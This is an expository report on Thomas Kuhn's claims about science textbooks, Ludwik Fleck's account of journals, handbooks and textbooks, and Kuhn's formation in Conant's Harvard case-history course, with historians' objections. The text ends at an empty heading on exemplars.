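# Kuhn on Textbooks and Solved Problems, and the Historians Who Disagreed

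## What Kuhn said about textbooks and why historians objected

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American historian and philosopher of science. He trained as a physicist at Harvard and turned to history with the support of the university's president, James Conant, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*. He is known mainly for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), in which he argued that science does not grow only by adding one discovery to another, and that a scientific community sometimes replaces its framework with one that conflicts with the old one.

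Kuhn thought that textbooks give almost everyone, including scientists, a false idea of how science develops. He compared inferring the nature of research from a textbook to inferring a nation's culture from a tourist brochure. But he also thought that textbooks train students very well, leaving them able to practise the science. Historians later read old textbooks closely, asked who had written them and for whom, and found many that did not fit his description.

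### Kuhn's vocabulary

Kuhn's terms are easiest to learn through a single example, and he returned several times to one from eighteenth-century chemistry. Most chemists of the time explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought all combustible bodies contained and released as they burned. In the 1770s the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier concluded that burning bodies instead take something in from the air. He later called it oxygen.

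A paradigm, in Kuhn's first sense, is an achievement that a scientific community takes as its model for further research. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of the book, he says the achievement must be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. One of his examples is Lavoisier's use of the balance to follow chemical reactions. Kuhn also used the word more loosely, for everything that the members of a community share, and in this sense he called the phlogiston theory a paradigm. Critics complained about the word's many meanings. Patton, in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, cites a 1970 count of twenty-one different uses in the book, and Kuhn later gave the narrow and wide senses separate names.

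Normal science is research that extends an accepted paradigm. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist, was doing normal science when he heated one solid after another and collected the gases, or "airs", that came off. Kuhn called the problems of normal science puzzles, meaning that the researcher can assume a solution exists and that accepted rules limit what counts as one. By this definition, a jigsaw of random pieces from two boxes is not a puzzle, and neither, Kuhn thought, is the search for a lasting peace. Priestley's rules included a standard test of how good a sample of air was. He mixed two volumes of a gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. A residue of about one volume meant ordinary air. Oxygen, which he got by heating red oxide of mercury, left roughly that much. Priestley identified it as nitrous oxide in 1774,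 and a year later as common air with less phlogiston than usual. Both answers fit the theory he had started with.

An anomaly is a result that goes against what the paradigm has led researchers to expect. For example, metals gain weight when roasted, although the phlogiston theory holds that they lose something. Chemists had long known about the gain and had mostly dismissed it, partly because few of them treated weight as the measure of how much matter a body contains. It became harder to dismiss as they came to use the balance routinely and to accept Newton's theory of gravitation. Some suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, others that a different substance entered the metal as the phlogiston left. According to Kuhn, by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists working on gases, and he considered this a usual symptom of crisis.

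A scientific revolution happens when a community replaces one paradigm with another that is at least partly incompatible with it. By 1777 Lavoisier held that oxygen was a distinct substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Chemists could not simply add this claim to the phlogiston theory, and Priestley rejected it for the rest of his life.

In a pre-paradigm period, rival schools share no model achievement and argue over foundations. Kuhn's examples are chemistry before Robert Boyle and Herman Boerhaave, optics before Newton, and electrical research before Benjamin Franklin. Each writer in such a period has to build the subject up from nothing, and responds to the other schools as much as to nature. Once a field accepts a paradigm, according to *The Route to Normal Science*, researchers can leave the foundations to textbook writers and report their own work in short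 articles that only colleagues can follow. Textbooks are therefore part of Kuhn's idea of a mature science, and he made two separate claims about them.

### Two claims about textbooks

Kuhn's first claim, which this report calls the transmission claim, is that students learn a science's paradigms by studying standard applications of its theories in textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises, and by practising on similar problems. They need not learn a set of rules first, because researchers can share a paradigm without being able to state rules that capture it. Since they have all worked from the same models, they seldom disagree about fundamentals afterwards. Kuhn illustrated the claim with a story about an investigator who asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because helium behaves like one in the kinetic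 theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum. Kuhn thought each answer reflected the problems the scientist had learned to solve. He later discussed at length how solved problems can teach so much, calling them exemplars.

Kuhn's second claim, the invisibility claim, is that textbook readers lose sight of scientific revolutions, both what they changed and the fact that they happened. After a revolution, scientists have to rewrite their textbooks because the problems, vocabulary and standards of the field have changed. According to Kuhn, the new textbooks mention earlier scientists only where their work looks like a contribution to present problems, and leave out the questions those scientists were actually asking. A student who reads that Priestley and Lavoisier discovered oxygen, but reads nothing about phlogiston, will see the episode as one more addition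 to a steadily growing body of knowledge. Kuhn extended the claim to popular science and much philosophy of science, which he thought were modeled on textbooks.

Kuhn presented the two claims as parts of one account. He suspected that leaving out the history helps with the training, since a student who has to master today's problems gains little from the details of discarded ones. But neither claim follows from the other. A chemistry textbook could open with a long, fair chapter on the phlogiston theory, including its successes and how Lavoisier's side won, and then teach students chemistry through solved problems. Transmission would be true of that book, but invisibility would not. Another book could contain no history, yet its readers might get very little from the exercises and learn to do research only years later, working beside an experienced chemist. That book would fit invisibility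 but not transmission. Testing transmission requires finding out what students can do after working through the problems. Invisibility can be tested by comparing textbooks with the historical record, but finding a textbook full of honest history doesn't show how its readers acquired their skill.

Much of the later criticism concerns a third claim of Kuhn's, that textbooks appear "only in the aftermath of a scientific revolution". The invisibility claim relies on this one, because an author can hardly present a result as settled while colleagues are still fighting over it. But the two claims are separate, because an author might write in the middle of a revolution and leave the dispute out.

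Historians have found textbooks that did more than pass on settled results. In *Pedagogy and Research*, Badino and Navarro (2013) introduced ten studies of early books on quantum theory, the physics of atoms and radiation developed between 1900 and the late 1920s, and argued that historians should treat such books as active contributors to science. Some authors put new research into them, as Otto Sackur did in 1913 when he made an old difficulty about the heat capacity of solids the starting point of his subject. Others took sides, such as Arnold Sommerfeld, a professor in Munich who used his book to spread his own version of the theory. In *Textbooks on the Map of Science Studies*, Bensaude-Vincent (2006) brought together studies of textbooks from countries such as Greece, Spain and Portugal, and reported that authors and translators there chose from foreign science what their own audiences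 could use. She observed that Kuhn had never considered that an audience might affect the contents of a science. These historians did not reject Kuhn entirely, and Badino and Navarro give him much of the credit for making scientific training a serious subject of study.

### What counts as a textbook

How badly such findings damage Kuhn depends a good deal on which books count as textbooks, and the meaning of the word has changed. It goes back to about 1730, when Nathan Bailey entered it in his *Dictionarium Britannicum*. He defined a text-book as a classical author whom university students wrote out with wide gaps between the lines, so that they could fill in the interpretation their master dictated. Bensaude-Vincent describes a printed version with double-spaced lines. Both versions were for studying old authors and had no connection with observing nature or making discoveries.

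By 1779 English writers were also using the word for any book that a reader took as the standard guide to a subject, whatever its original purpose. One essayist that year said he would use Lord Chesterfield's letters as his text-book for the occasion. The sense of a book written specially for students became the usual one later. People wrote books for teaching long before the word existed, but Bensaude-Vincent dates the textbook as a distinct kind of scientific publication to the nineteenth century, when science became compulsory in a number of European universities and in schools. Kuhn's dates agree with hers. In *The Route to Normal Science* he says textbooks became popular early in the nineteenth century, and later still in younger sciences, and that famous classics did a similar job before that. Taken strictly, then, his claims about textbooks reach back only to about 1800, though in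 places he wrote more broadly of "textbooks or their equivalent".

Five kinds of text come up again and again in the dispute.

| Kind of text | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | A book that an author writes for students to learn a subject from | Any current introduction to physics with exercises |
| Treatise | A systematic account of a whole subject, useful to people who already know some of it | James Clerk Maxwell's *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* |
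| Handbook | An ordered synthesis that experts make from scattered journal papers | The "vademecum" of Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician who wrote about science in the 1930s |
| Lecture notes | The record of a course as one teacher gave it, which the teacher may work up into a book | Sommerfeld's lectures and seminars, the basis of his *Atombau und Spektrallinien* |
| Classic | An original achievement that later researchers study as a model | Newton's *Principia* |

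Books often cross the line between textbook and classic. Bensaude-Vincent counts Maxwell's treatise among the textbooks of famous scientists, along with Georges Cuvier's lectures on comparative anatomy and Lavoisier's *Elements of Chemistry*. Kuhn grouped Lavoisier's book with the *Principia*, among the classics that served a similar purpose before textbooks took over. If Lavoisier's book was a textbook, then a textbook helped to make a revolution and Kuhn was wrong about timing, but if it was a classic, it is no counterexample. Patton is friendlier to Kuhn but also blurs the line, reading his first definition of a paradigm as a scientific achievement that becomes a textbook. That reading suits the *Principia*, from which people did learn physics. It fits poorly with Kuhn's own remark that modern textbooks recount the great achievements but seldom in their original form.

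Defining textbooks by their purpose also gives a different list of books than defining them by their use. In a 1963 essay that Badino and Navarro quote, Kuhn described textbooks as works written especially for students. Badino and Navarro leave out popular books, and they count some books as textbooks mainly because people taught quantum physics from them in universities, whatever the author intended. Their choice is reasonable for a subject that had hardly any textbooks written for students yet, but it also makes their conclusion easier to reach. Teachers in a field still in upheaval will use whatever research-oriented books they can find, and those are the books most likely to contain new science.

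Fleck's idea of the handbook, or vademecum, causes a similar confusion. Badino and Navarro treat the handbook as the medium through which scientists teach, and Patton equates it with what Kuhn called textbook science. But Fleck thought it did more than teach beginners, because the plan experts follow in selecting and arranging its material goes on to guide later research, including the choice of methods and of people for important posts.

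## Ludwik Fleck on journals, handbooks and textbooks (1935)

In 1830, long before Kuhn, the French philosopher Auguste Comte explained why scientists leave the history of their results out of teaching texts. According to Bensaude-Vincent, he distinguished two ways of setting out a science. The historical order presents discoveries in the sequence in which people made them, while the dogmatic order rebuilds the whole subject as one connected system and ignores how people arrived at it. Comte thought that teaching needed the dogmatic order, because nobody can retrace in one lifetime all the steps that humanity took. He also thought that teachers had to choose one order, since mixing the two gives a poor and biased account of the past. *"Textbook Science" before and after Structure* (2024) argues that science textbooks still follow Comte's ahistorical method, and that this hides the role of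 accident in cases where scientists had no rule for deciding which theory to accept.

A century after Comte, the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard made a stronger claim than his. In 1938 he described physics textbooks as repetitive, tightly controlled and prescriptive, more like commandments than descriptions of nature. He regarded the gap between making science and teaching it as a mark of a properly scientific age. Both men held that researchers produce knowledge and textbook writers arrange it afterwards, whereas Ludwik Fleck thought that arranging knowledge was part of producing it.

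### Thought collectives and thought styles

Fleck (1896–1961) was a Polish-Jewish bacteriologist in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, who ran his own laboratory and worked in hospital departments that diagnosed syphilis. In 1933 he sent a manuscript to Moritz Schlick, the philosopher who led the Vienna Circle. Engler, Renn and Schemmel (2018), in *Ludwik Fleck, Entstehung und Entwicklung einer wissenschaftlichen Tatsache*, quote his cover letter. Fleck complained that philosophers took nearly all their examples from physics, astronomy and chemistry, which everyone had learned too thoroughly at school to examine afresh. He added that people get most of their knowledge "simply from textbooks", not from their senses. So he chose a fact from his own specialty. The book, whose English title is *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*, came out in Basel in 1935 and had little influence until the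 1960s.

Fleck's basic unit is the thought collective, a community of people who exchange ideas. Its members come to share a thought style, which he defined as a readiness to perceive in a particular direction. They find the same problems interesting, treat the same judgments as obvious and use the same methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* gives his example of a layperson who tries to describe a laboratory experiment, but produces a long account full of accidental details and misses whatever matters to the scientists. A medical expert sees more because teachers have shown her many cases of a disease, along with cases of other diseases she must learn to tell apart from it. Kuhn later gave a similar account of how students learn to see one problem as like another.

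A developed thought collective has an inner circle of experts, which Fleck called esoteric, and an outer, exoteric circle of laypeople who rely on them. Within the inner circle, he separated the vanguard, who work on a given problem, from a larger body of general specialists. The outer circle also affects the inner one, because researchers need public support. Fleck thought scientists had made progress against syphilis partly because people found the disease shameful and demanded a remedy. He made the more doubtful claim that tuberculosis research had lagged because people considered that disease romantic. So in 1935 Fleck had already allowed for the influence of audiences, which Bensaude-Vincent found missing in Comte, Bachelard and Kuhn.

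### Four kinds of text

Fleck matched kinds of scientific writing to these groups. The vanguard write journal papers for other researchers, using cautious phrases such as "it seems that" or "as we tried to prove". Their papers often contradict one another.

General specialists turn journal papers into the handbook. Textbooks are for newcomers, who read them while they learn to experiment under supervision. Fleck considered this stage dogmatic because it leads the student into a closed world. Popular works are for the outer circle. They are written to be vivid, leave out the complications and replace the researchers' caution with "it is a fact that" or "as science has proven".

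Future scientists usually start with popular science books. According to Fleck, by the time they open a textbook they have therefore already picked up the idea that facts have no authors. On his account, part of the effect Kuhn blamed on textbooks comes earlier.

Fleck did not always distinguish the handbook from the textbook. In a 1936 essay he assigned the textbook the role he had given the handbook, writing that the textbook "changes the subjective judgment of an author into a proven fact".

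### How the Wassermann test became a fact

Fleck's main case was the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis. It depends on complement, a component of blood serum that antibodies use up when they bind to their target. A technician mixes the patient's serum with complement and an extract called the antigen, then adds red blood cells along with an antibody against them. The red cells burst if complement is still available. If something in the patient's serum has already used it up, they stay whole and the test is positive.

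The test drew on a centuries-old belief that syphilitics had foul blood. Fleck called vague beliefs of this kind proto-ideas. He thought they give research its direction, and that a shared mood gives it energy. In this case the mood came from public demand for a remedy and from national rivalry, which led the German government to help organize research teams.

The claim first appeared in a journal in 1906, in a paper by August Wassermann, Albert Neisser and Carl Bruck. They applied Jules Bordet and Octave Gengou's existing procedure to syphilis. Garrison, Morton and Norman list the paper as two pages long in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*. According to Fleck, researchers at this stage describe a new phenomenon by comparing it with familiar ones and warn that the comparison may fail. They often can't reproduce their results and don't know why.

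By 1920 the Wassermann test was in almost universal use and many people had modified it, according to Hinton's *A Standardized Method of Performing the Wassermann Reaction*, which set out one procedure that public laboratories in Massachusetts had adopted. Fleck estimated that the literature on the reaction had reached about ten thousand papers by 1934. He thought every reader understands a paper a little differently from how its writer meant it, so after enough exchanges the idea belongs to the whole collective and nobody can say who created it.

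A medical manual shows the final form of the claim, though the example is not Fleck's own. In *Complement Fixation*, a section of *A Manual of Pathology*, McConnell describes the test as a way of diagnosing syphilis by finding in the patient's blood a substance "not present in normal blood". He doesn't hedge, and he names no one except the person the test is named after. Badino and Navarro describe a scale by the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar that fits this change. A type 1 statement ties a belief to a particular person and particular conditions, and a type 5 statement is so widely accepted that nobody needs to say it. McConnell's sentence is a type 4 statement, which asserts openly and without qualification that one thing has a particular relationship with another. Latour and Woolgar found many type 4 statements in textbooks.

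McConnell also writes of a "syphilitic antigen" and a "syphilitic antibody". According to Whonamedit's *Wassermann's reaction*, the extract usually comes from a bull's heart, and its active substance is a fat-like compound unrelated to syphilis. The antibodies are common in syphilis patients but sometimes appear in malaria and leprosy too. The manual's impersonal wording therefore presented a useful test and a mistaken explanation in the same way, and a reader could not have told which of them the evidence supported.

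Historians have questioned Fleck's detailed account of the discovery. Eva Hedfors criticized his competence in the history of medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and has also accused him of using his sources on the reaction selectively. These criticisms weaken his account, but they do less damage to his observations about how scientists write, which anyone can check against the journals and manuals.

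### The handbook as a mosaic

Fleck compared the handbook to a mosaic made from many colored stones. He argued that its author can't simply add journal papers together, because some of them conflict, and that printing them side by side would not produce the closed system a handbook is meant to provide. The author therefore has to select results and put them in order, and he can't learn how to do this from any single paper.

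Fleck thought the handbook author's plan guides later research partly by settling which concepts count as basic. Doctors had at different times defined syphilis as a carnal scourge, as whatever mercury cured, and as a set of symptoms. Under the first definition gonorrhea was a form of syphilis, and under the second a patient whom mercury did not help had some other disease. An author who adopts one of these definitions also decides which patients later researchers will study.

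Fleck thought that authors' choices were constrained. He distinguished the active elements of knowledge, which a collective contributes, from the passive ones, which follow regardless of what anyone wants. If chemists set the atomic weight of oxygen at 16, the weight of hydrogen has to be 1.008. The 16 is a convention, but the ratio of about 15.9 to 1 is not. He also held that other choices could have led to a different but equally coherent system. For example, a rival theory held that protozoa-like structures cause syphilis, and he thought that with enough support it would have produced a somewhat different disease, with its own tests and treatments. This example is speculative, because nobody can check how far scientists would have developed the rival theory before passive elements constrained it.

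Kuhn said much less about this kind of work. He wrote that textbooks address "an already articulated body of problems, data, and theory". In his account, textbook writers select mostly from the past and receive the current paradigm from researchers more or less complete. Which description is better depends on how much disagreement remains when the author starts writing. Someone writing an introduction to mechanics today has few scientific disputes left to settle, so Kuhn's account is adequate. But Sommerfeld wrote while physicists still disagreed about much of quantum theory, and his book is much closer to Fleck's mosaic. Fleck's strongest claim, that the plan of a handbook affects whole careers, needs evidence from particular handbooks and the research that followed them, which his passage on the mosaic does not provide.

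### What Kuhn took from Fleck

In the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that Fleck's book had anticipated many of his own ideas and helped him realize that they might need a place in the sociology of the scientific community. In his foreword to the 1979 English translation, he recalled finding the book through a footnote in a work by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. This surprised him, since Reichenbach did not think that facts have life cycles. Kuhn called Fleck's book "a brilliant and largely unexploited resource" and singled out, among other subjects, the relation between journal science and handbook science. But he disliked the notion of a thought collective because it suggested to him a sociology of the collective mind, a perspective he had found "vaguely repulsive".

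Scholars disagree about how much Kuhn owed to Fleck. Lorenzano (2010), in *Presentación del Prólogo de T. S. Kuhn a la traducción inglesa*, argues that Kuhn's thought originated in Fleck's and that the debt was larger than Kuhn admitted. Jarnicki and Greif (2022), in *The Aristotle Experience Revisited*, concede that there is no conclusive proof that Kuhn took ideas directly from Fleck, but find indirect evidence of influence in how Kuhn's story of his first insight, while reading Aristotle, developed over time. Mößner (2011), in *Thought Styles and Paradigms*, warns against treating the two theories as the same because Fleck had some of the ideas first.

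Fleck differs from Kuhn in two ways that affect the dispute about textbooks. He thought that science changes all the time, since each new fact slightly alters the earlier ones, and that general specialists have to keep revising their syntheses. He also had no need for Kuhn's claim that textbooks appear only after a revolution, so a textbook written during an upheaval does not count against his account.

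Kuhn and Fleck also explained new ideas in different ways. Both thought scientific training was dogmatic, which makes it hard to see how anyone who has been through it comes to think differently. Kuhn's answer was that people with rigid training notice when something goes wrong, and that anomalies can build up into a crisis. Fleck's answer was that members of a collective constantly misunderstand one another, partly because each also belongs to other collectives, and that new ideas come out of these misunderstandings. The answers are partly compatible, since Fleck also thought that complications and exceptions eventually force scientists to revise their concepts, and Kuhn could accept that researchers misread each other. But Kuhn thought shared training keeps disagreement over fundamentals rare until a crisis, whereas Fleck thought small departures occur all the time.

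### Whether historians of teaching should start from Fleck

Historians of scientific training had mostly drawn on Kuhn and on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how schools, prisons and armies discipline people. Olesko (2006), who had written a study of physics teaching in nineteenth-century Königsberg, argued in *Science Pedagogy as a Category of Historical Analysis* that they would do better to turn to Fleck. She proposed using Fleck's categories of experience, sensation and cognition, and she valued his insistence that scientific training takes place within a wider culture. She also used his account of publishing to assess the state of research on textbooks.

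Fleck's categories cover things that a study of textbooks alone would miss. A student who has read how to perform the Wassermann test still has to learn to recognize a positive result, which is a matter of sensation. Fleck wrote that scientists are drilled for experience on traditional patterns, but that nobody can simply hand them that experience. In his view, teachers can initiate a student into a field, but only personal experience makes the student capable of independent work. This is a more cautious view of teaching than Kuhn's transmission claim, and it gives historians a reason to study laboratories and apprenticeships as well as books. Fleck's attention to laypeople is also useful to anyone who studies how publishers, parents or governments affect what students read.

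There are also reasons to hesitate about relying on Fleck. He developed his ideas in a diagnostic laboratory, where trained perception matters a great deal. Students of theoretical physics spend much of their time calculating, and Kuhn has far more to say about what they gain from a worked problem. Fleck's thought collective is also hard to pin down, because he counted even a group that lasted no longer than a conversation. That definition gives little help to a historian who wants to know which collective a textbook was training people for. Evidence is also harder to find, because a student's sensations and experience leave few traces, while old textbooks survive in large numbers. Historians who follow Olesko's advice have to look for those traces in laboratory notebooks, instruments and letters, which no longer exist for many courses.

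## Conant's Harvard case histories and Kuhn's training as a physicist (1945–1959)

Kuhn read Fleck's book as a junior fellow at Harvard. *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?* (Wray, 2021) dates this reading to 1949 at the earliest. By then Kuhn already had the problem that Fleck helped him think about. It came from a course he taught to non-science undergraduates while finishing a doctorate in physics.

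### Science for citizens

Conant, Harvard's president and a chemist, conceived the course. In 1936 he proposed a reform of liberal education centered on historical studies, according to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), and in 1943 he appointed a committee to work out the details. Its report, *General Education in a Free Society*, came out in 1945. General education meant broad courses outside a student's main subject. Conant was convinced that science was central to a free and democratic society, as Matthews (2022) notes in *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education*, and most of its citizens would never work in a laboratory.

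Conant explained what these students needed in the Terry Lectures at Yale, published as *On Understanding Science* (1947). He thought that an intelligent layman who listens to scientists planning an experiment usually misses the point because he lacks the perspective of someone who has done research, and that teaching him more facts does not help. As a substitute for doing research, Conant proposed studying a few historical investigations closely. He preferred early ones because a beginner can follow them with little mathematics. In his definition, quoted by Today in Science History, science emerges where experiments and observations give rise to new concepts, which lead to further experiments. A student who learns only the current laws sees very little of that process.

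### Boyle's air pump as a case

Conant's collection, *Harvard Case Histories in Experimental Science*, opens with Robert Boyle's work on air and goes on to the overthrow of the phlogiston theory, early ideas of temperature and heat, and the atomic theory. Harvard first issued the Boyle case in 1948 as a document for the course Natural Sciences 4. The 1950 edition, *Robert Boyle's Experiments in Pneumatics*, has seventy pages on a subject that a physics textbook can cover in one or two.

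Students read Boyle's own reports, with Conant's commentary. The story starts in the 1640s, when Evangelista Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury and upended it in a dish. The mercury stayed about thirty inches high, and he explained that the weight of the air pressing on the mercury in the dish held it up. Boyle put such a tube inside a glass vessel and pumped out the air. The mercury sank, and it rose again when he let air back in.

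A reader of these reports has to ask what Boyle expected to happen, why the mercury never sank all the way down (Boyle blamed leaks), and what someone who rejected Torricelli's explanation could still argue. The Jesuit Francis Line rejected it, arguing that air was too weak to support so much mercury and that an invisible thread at the top of the tube was pulling the mercury up. Boyle replied in 1662 with a J-shaped tube, closed at its short end. He poured mercury into the long arm until the trapped air had shrunk to a quarter of its original volume, and this air held up a column of mercury far taller than Torricelli's. Boyle's law came from the measurements he made for this reply.

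The episode illustrates Conant's definition well. The idea that air has weight suggested an experiment, a new instrument made the experiment possible, and an argument with a critic then led to a numerical law that nobody had set out to find.

In a standard physics course the law comes first. The textbook says that pressure times volume stays constant if the temperature does, works an example and sets some problems. If a gas fills 12 liters at a pressure of one atmosphere, the student learns to calculate that it will press with four atmospheres when squeezed into 3. Boyle's own figures can serve as practice. He recorded the length of the trapped air and the pressure on it, both in inches:

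| Length of trapped air | Pressure (inches of mercury) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 2/16 | 349.5 |
| 6 | 58 13/16 | 352.9 |
| 3 | 117 9/16 | 352.7 |

In Le Moyne College's introductory exercise *Boyle's Law*, students use a spreadsheet to verify the law from Boyle's 1662 text. The products of pressure and volume agree to within about one percent. The students work with a historical source, but they know the answer before they start and have no reason to ask about Line.

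Even the name "Boyle's law" simplifies the history. Distillations' *Full Boyle* (2012) holds that Boyle never stated the law outright, while Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* finds its first statement in his 1662 edition. Both have a point, because Boyle printed his measurements beside the values predicted by the hypothesis that pressure and volume are inversely proportional, and let the reader compare them. Conant's students could see this, but they might finish the seventy pages unable to solve a gas problem that a physics student could do in a minute. That was acceptable in a course not meant to train physicists.

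### A physicist among the historical cases

Kuhn's education had been almost entirely of the standard kind. In a 1989 interview with Sigurdsson (2016), in *The Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, he said he arrived at Harvard in 1940 undecided between mathematics and physics, and chose physics after his father told him it offered a few more jobs. After the attack on Pearl Harbor he took a lot of electronics and less physics. He graduated in 1943 and went to work on jamming German radar, which he found "something of a drag". He calculated, for instance, how strong an echo various ships would return, using formulas in which he knew that some of the key numbers might be wrong by a factor of ten.

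After the war Kuhn wrote a thesis on the properties of metals such as sodium, under the theorist John Van Vleck. In *Practice All the Way Down*, Galison goes through the books and papers Kuhn cited, including Whittaker and Watson's standard mathematics textbook, Edwin Kemble's textbook of quantum mechanics and Van Vleck's book on electric and magnetic susceptibilities. An earlier physicist had calculated one energy for lithium as 0.700 in the usual units, and Kuhn got 0.706. His approximation method is still used, but he was working within a theory that other people had created twenty years before, which is the kind of work he later called normal science.

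Kuhn already doubted that he wanted a career in physics when Conant asked him to help teach the case-history course. Conant wanted a case on mechanics but, as a chemist, could not imagine how to write one. "You're a physicist, go find out!" he told Kuhn. Newton was too complicated for a case history, so Kuhn settled on Galileo and had to find out what people had believed before him.

This led Kuhn to Aristotle's *Physics* in the summer of 1947. Wray reconstructs the episode from accounts that Kuhn published from 1977 onward. Kuhn began by asking how much mechanics the Aristotelians knew and how much they left for Galileo and Newton to discover. By that measure Aristotle knew almost no mechanics, and most of what he wrote about it was wrong, which was hard to reconcile with centuries of respect for him. Then Kuhn noticed that Aristotle's subject was change of every kind, including a child's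 growth and a stone's fall. Aristotle treated a body's position as one of its qualities, so a moving body was changing in much the same way as a ripening fruit. Newton, by contrast, treated steady motion as a state that continues by itself. Kuhn came to think that his questions had assumed a kind of physics that Aristotle was not doing.

Kuhn's training had made him a competent physicist, but it had also led him to misread much of the history of physics. A case course could correct the misreading, and Kuhn began to ask how textbooks affected the people who learned from them. In 1951 he gave the Lowell Lectures, a public series in Boston. According to Galison, he blamed "textbook science" for the widespread belief that scientists reason from observations up to theories, which he called a fable. He told the audience that he and his colleagues had built Galileo's inclined plane and got it to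 work as the textbooks describe, but only with the best modern machine tools and at a cost of more than $500. He concluded that Galileo could not have reached his law through such precise measurements.

In these lectures Kuhn explained how textbooks mislead, but not how they produce good scientists. Wray thinks Kuhn could not explain this until the late 1950s because he had no account of what researchers do between revolutions. In the spring of 1958 he added a passage to a paper on measurement, describing most research as a "mopping-up operation" after a theoretical breakthrough. That year, at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in California, he still had trouble describing what scientists agree on as a set of axioms and definitions. The difficulty eased when he decided that much of their agreement concerns model achievements, or paradigms.

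### Where the idea of learning by example came from

In *Kuhn's education*, a talk at Cambridge (Isaac 2011), the historian Joel Isaac pointed out that Kuhn made large claims about learning from examples without systematically studying past textbooks or teaching. Isaac attributes these claims to Kuhn's years at Harvard among people who taught by cases, a method its law school had adopted in the 1870s. He also found that chapter five of *Structure*, which argues that scientists can share a paradigm without sharing rules, was a very late addition. In that chapter Kuhn appealed to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that we use a word like "game" correctly although no single feature is common to all games. In Isaac's account, Wittgenstein gave Kuhn a philosophical defense of something he had already absorbed as a teacher.

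For *Kuhn's Education* (2012), Isaac worked from Kuhn's unpublished papers at MIT. The notes cite Kuhn's 1947 statement of objectives for a general education course, talks on the subject from 1949 and 1951, a 1955 piece called "Can the Layman Know Science?" and the next-to-last draft of *Structure* from 1960. These are good sources for what Kuhn was doing in those years, and the draft is good evidence that the chapter came late. The link between that earlier work and the chapter is Isaac's inference. The difficulty with this inference is that Conant's students read about Boyle to learn what research is like and were not expected to do any, whereas law students read cases to argue the next one, much as physics students work problems to solve the next one.

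Galison puts more weight on Kuhn's own physics. He argues that by the end of the war Kuhn had a strong sense that physicists need shared models and textbooks, because his work had depended on them. Galison's evidence includes the wartime reports, the physics papers, letters, a 1949 notebook and the scripts of the Lowell Lectures. His account explains better than Isaac's why Kuhn's typical scientist is a lone researcher extending someone else's theory with a few standard books to hand. It is weaker on learning, because the citations show that Kuhn used textbooks but not what he thought he had gained from their exercises. The 1949 notebook is mostly about the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's studies of how children acquire ideas such as speed. Galison considers Piaget the central figure in Kuhn's early thinking.

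One of Galison's finds supports both sides. At the end of his fifth Lowell Lecture, Kuhn gave the audience a homework problem. A square array is made of two alternating types of square, and two opposite corners are missing. Can it be covered with pieces that each cover two adjacent squares? In the next lecture he told them to think of a checkerboard and dominoes. Opposite corners have the same color, so if the missing ones are black, 32 red squares and 30 black ones remain. Each domino covers one of each, so thirty dominoes leave two red squares, and no domino can cover both. Kuhn called the puzzle a "paradigm" of how a change of orientation works. He meant only that it was a good illustration, but his listeners had solved a strange problem by seeing it as a familiar one, which is very close to what he later said physics students do. He had gotten this far by 1951, several years before he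 mentioned Wittgenstein in his drafts.

Two other scholars look to politics. Steve Fuller, in *Thomas Kuhn: A Philosophical History for Our Times* (2000), argues that Kuhn's closed communities of scientists, who train their own successors and choose their own problems, suited Conant's wish to protect research from public control. George Reisch, in *The Politics of Paradigms* (2019), connects Kuhn's picture of minds held by a conceptual framework with American fears about ideology and indoctrination, in which Conant took a prominent public part. Fuller relies largely on published writings and on Conant's position as Kuhn's patron, while Reisch draws more on archives. The patronage is not in doubt, since the encyclopedia entry *Kuhn, Thomas Samuel* records that Kuhn became a junior fellow in 1948 on Conant's recommendation, and Kuhn wrote in a 1957 preface, quoted by Matthews, that Conant had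 "fathered" Kuhn's own Copernican revolution.

Some of Kuhn's words also fit Reisch's reading. When he applied for a Guggenheim fellowship, probably in late 1953, he proposed to study "established scientific theories as ideologies which direct experimentation". But Galison reports that in the Lowell Lectures Kuhn named economic, social and political forces as possible causes of scientific crises and then deliberately left them out. He had also listed an article on Soviet science in his 1949 notebook but written nothing more about it. Wray objects to Reisch's claim in an earlier essay that the philosophy of *Structure* was largely in place by 1951, since Reisch concedes that the theory of paradigms was still missing. The political account explains why the course existed and why Conant wanted a young physicist to teach it, but it explains much less about why a student should learn more from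 a solved problem than from a rule.

In his Guggenheim application, Kuhn wrote that a profession perpetuates itself through its "texts and teaching programs", so by 1953 he already thought that textbooks pass on a science's theories. He had not yet claimed that the solved problems are what pass them on. Wray's and Isaac's evidence dates that claim to between about 1958 and 1960. By then he had been familiar with both the case course and the physics for a decade, and he probably needed both. The physics gave him the solved problems, and teaching non-scientists gave him a reason to think about how anyone learns from a particular example.

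Kuhn left Harvard in 1956, after years of using historical cases to free undergraduates from the textbook picture of science. Three years later, at a Utah conference on identifying creative scientific talent, he defended rigorous textbook training for future scientists. Hanne Andersen, whom Matthews quotes, finds in Kuhn's early writing on education the claims that scientific training makes students think alike and that science needs this in order to progress. His advice is consistent with the Harvard course if citizens and physicists need different things from their teachers. But Kuhn had discovered what his own textbooks left out only because Conant had him prepare a lecture on mechanics for people who would never be physicists, and the training he recommended in Utah includes no comparable assignment.

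## Learning a science through solved problems: Kuhn on exemplars (1959–1974)

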